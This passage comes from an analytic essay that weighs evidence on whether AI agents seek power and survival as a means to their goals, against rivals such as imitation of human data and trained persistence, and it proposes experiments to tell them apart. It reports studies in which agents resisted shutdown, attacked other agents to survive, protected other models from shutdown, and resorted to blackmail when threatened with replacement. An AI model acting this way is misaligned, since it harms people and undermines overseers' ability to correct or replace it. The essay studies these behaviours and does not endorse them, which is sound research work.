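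Other experiments produced survival behaviour without giving the agent a goal that survival would serve. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to stay alive. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but set no objective. When two agents were close to starvation, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials. That fell to 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only six trials of each kind. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival habits that models pick up from their training data.

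In another case, models protected other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that the behaviour may reflect patterns learned from human data, since people try to save their relatives and even strangers. An agent trying only to keep its own power would have no obvious reason to protect another model, unless it expected that model's help.

No rival in the table explains all the evidence by itself, which is the best argument for premise 6. But we can combine the rivals. Perhaps power is useful to many agents, as the theorems suggest, but agents pursue it only where selection, imitation or training has separately led them to. This combined rival makes all four bodies of evidence about as probable as Goal Pursuit does. Defenders can object that it is a patchwork, like the particle theory of light, but the objection is weaker here because the pieces have independent support. We know that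 selection favours organisms that reproduce, and Kutasov and colleagues changed models' behaviour by changing the stories they learned from.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that this combined rival is true if Goal Pursuit is false. The four bodies of evidence could then multiply the odds of Goal Pursuit by at most 3.3, which would raise a prior probability of 10% to no more than 27%, even if all their errors were separate.

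### Findings that would separate the thesis from its rivals

A source that can't share the common error is much more useful than another source that might. In the calculation with a 20% chance of such an error, a fifth positive result from a source that might share it would lower the probability of Goal Pursuit from 46% to 43%. A positive result from an equally good source that certainly didn't share the error would instead raise the probability from 46% to 72%.

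Agents trained without human text could not be imitating it. Researchers could train them by trial and error in simulated worlds, give them many goals, and see whether they gathered more resources than each goal required. The goals would have to vary, because an agent rewarded for collecting energy would collect it whether or not Goal Pursuit was true. A positive result would be strong evidence against imitation, though trained persistence might still explain it if every agent had learned to overcome obstacles.

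Language models trained only on old texts could provide part of this test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several others, including one whose training text ends in 1875. If these models resisted shutdown as often as current models do, we could largely rule out imitation of recent stories about AI, but not imitation of people. They might also be imitating older fiction, since *Frankenstein* appeared in 1818 and Karel Čapek's play about a robot rebellion in 1920. Such models may also be too weak to act as agents, in which case their failure to seek power would mean very little. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind.

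The thesis also predicts that agents will not seek power where it is useless to them, and seeing this could support the thesis more than another alarming result would. *Instrumental Choices* provides a modest example, since models almost never took the useless shortcuts. However, trained persistence predicts the same result, because a useless shortcut does not help with the task.

In a sharper test, researchers would tell an agent that a better system will soon replace it and pursue exactly the same goal. An agent that values its survival only as a means to that goal should accept the replacement, while one that imitates threatened people or machines should often resist. The existing evidence fits the thesis poorly. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, a threat of replacement led to harmful behaviour even when the company's goals did not conflict with the model's. If the new system would have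 served the model's goals at least as well, blackmail did nothing to advance them.

Researchers could extend this to many goals. Before running any agents, they could use the theorems to list 50 goals that a resource would help with and 50 that it would not. If agents then sought the resource for 45 of the first group and only 5 of the second, imitation would be a poor explanation, because an agent that merely copied ambitious people would seek it about equally often for both groups. To test trained persistence as well, researchers would need a resource that agents could gain only by taking on extra work before any obstacle appeared.
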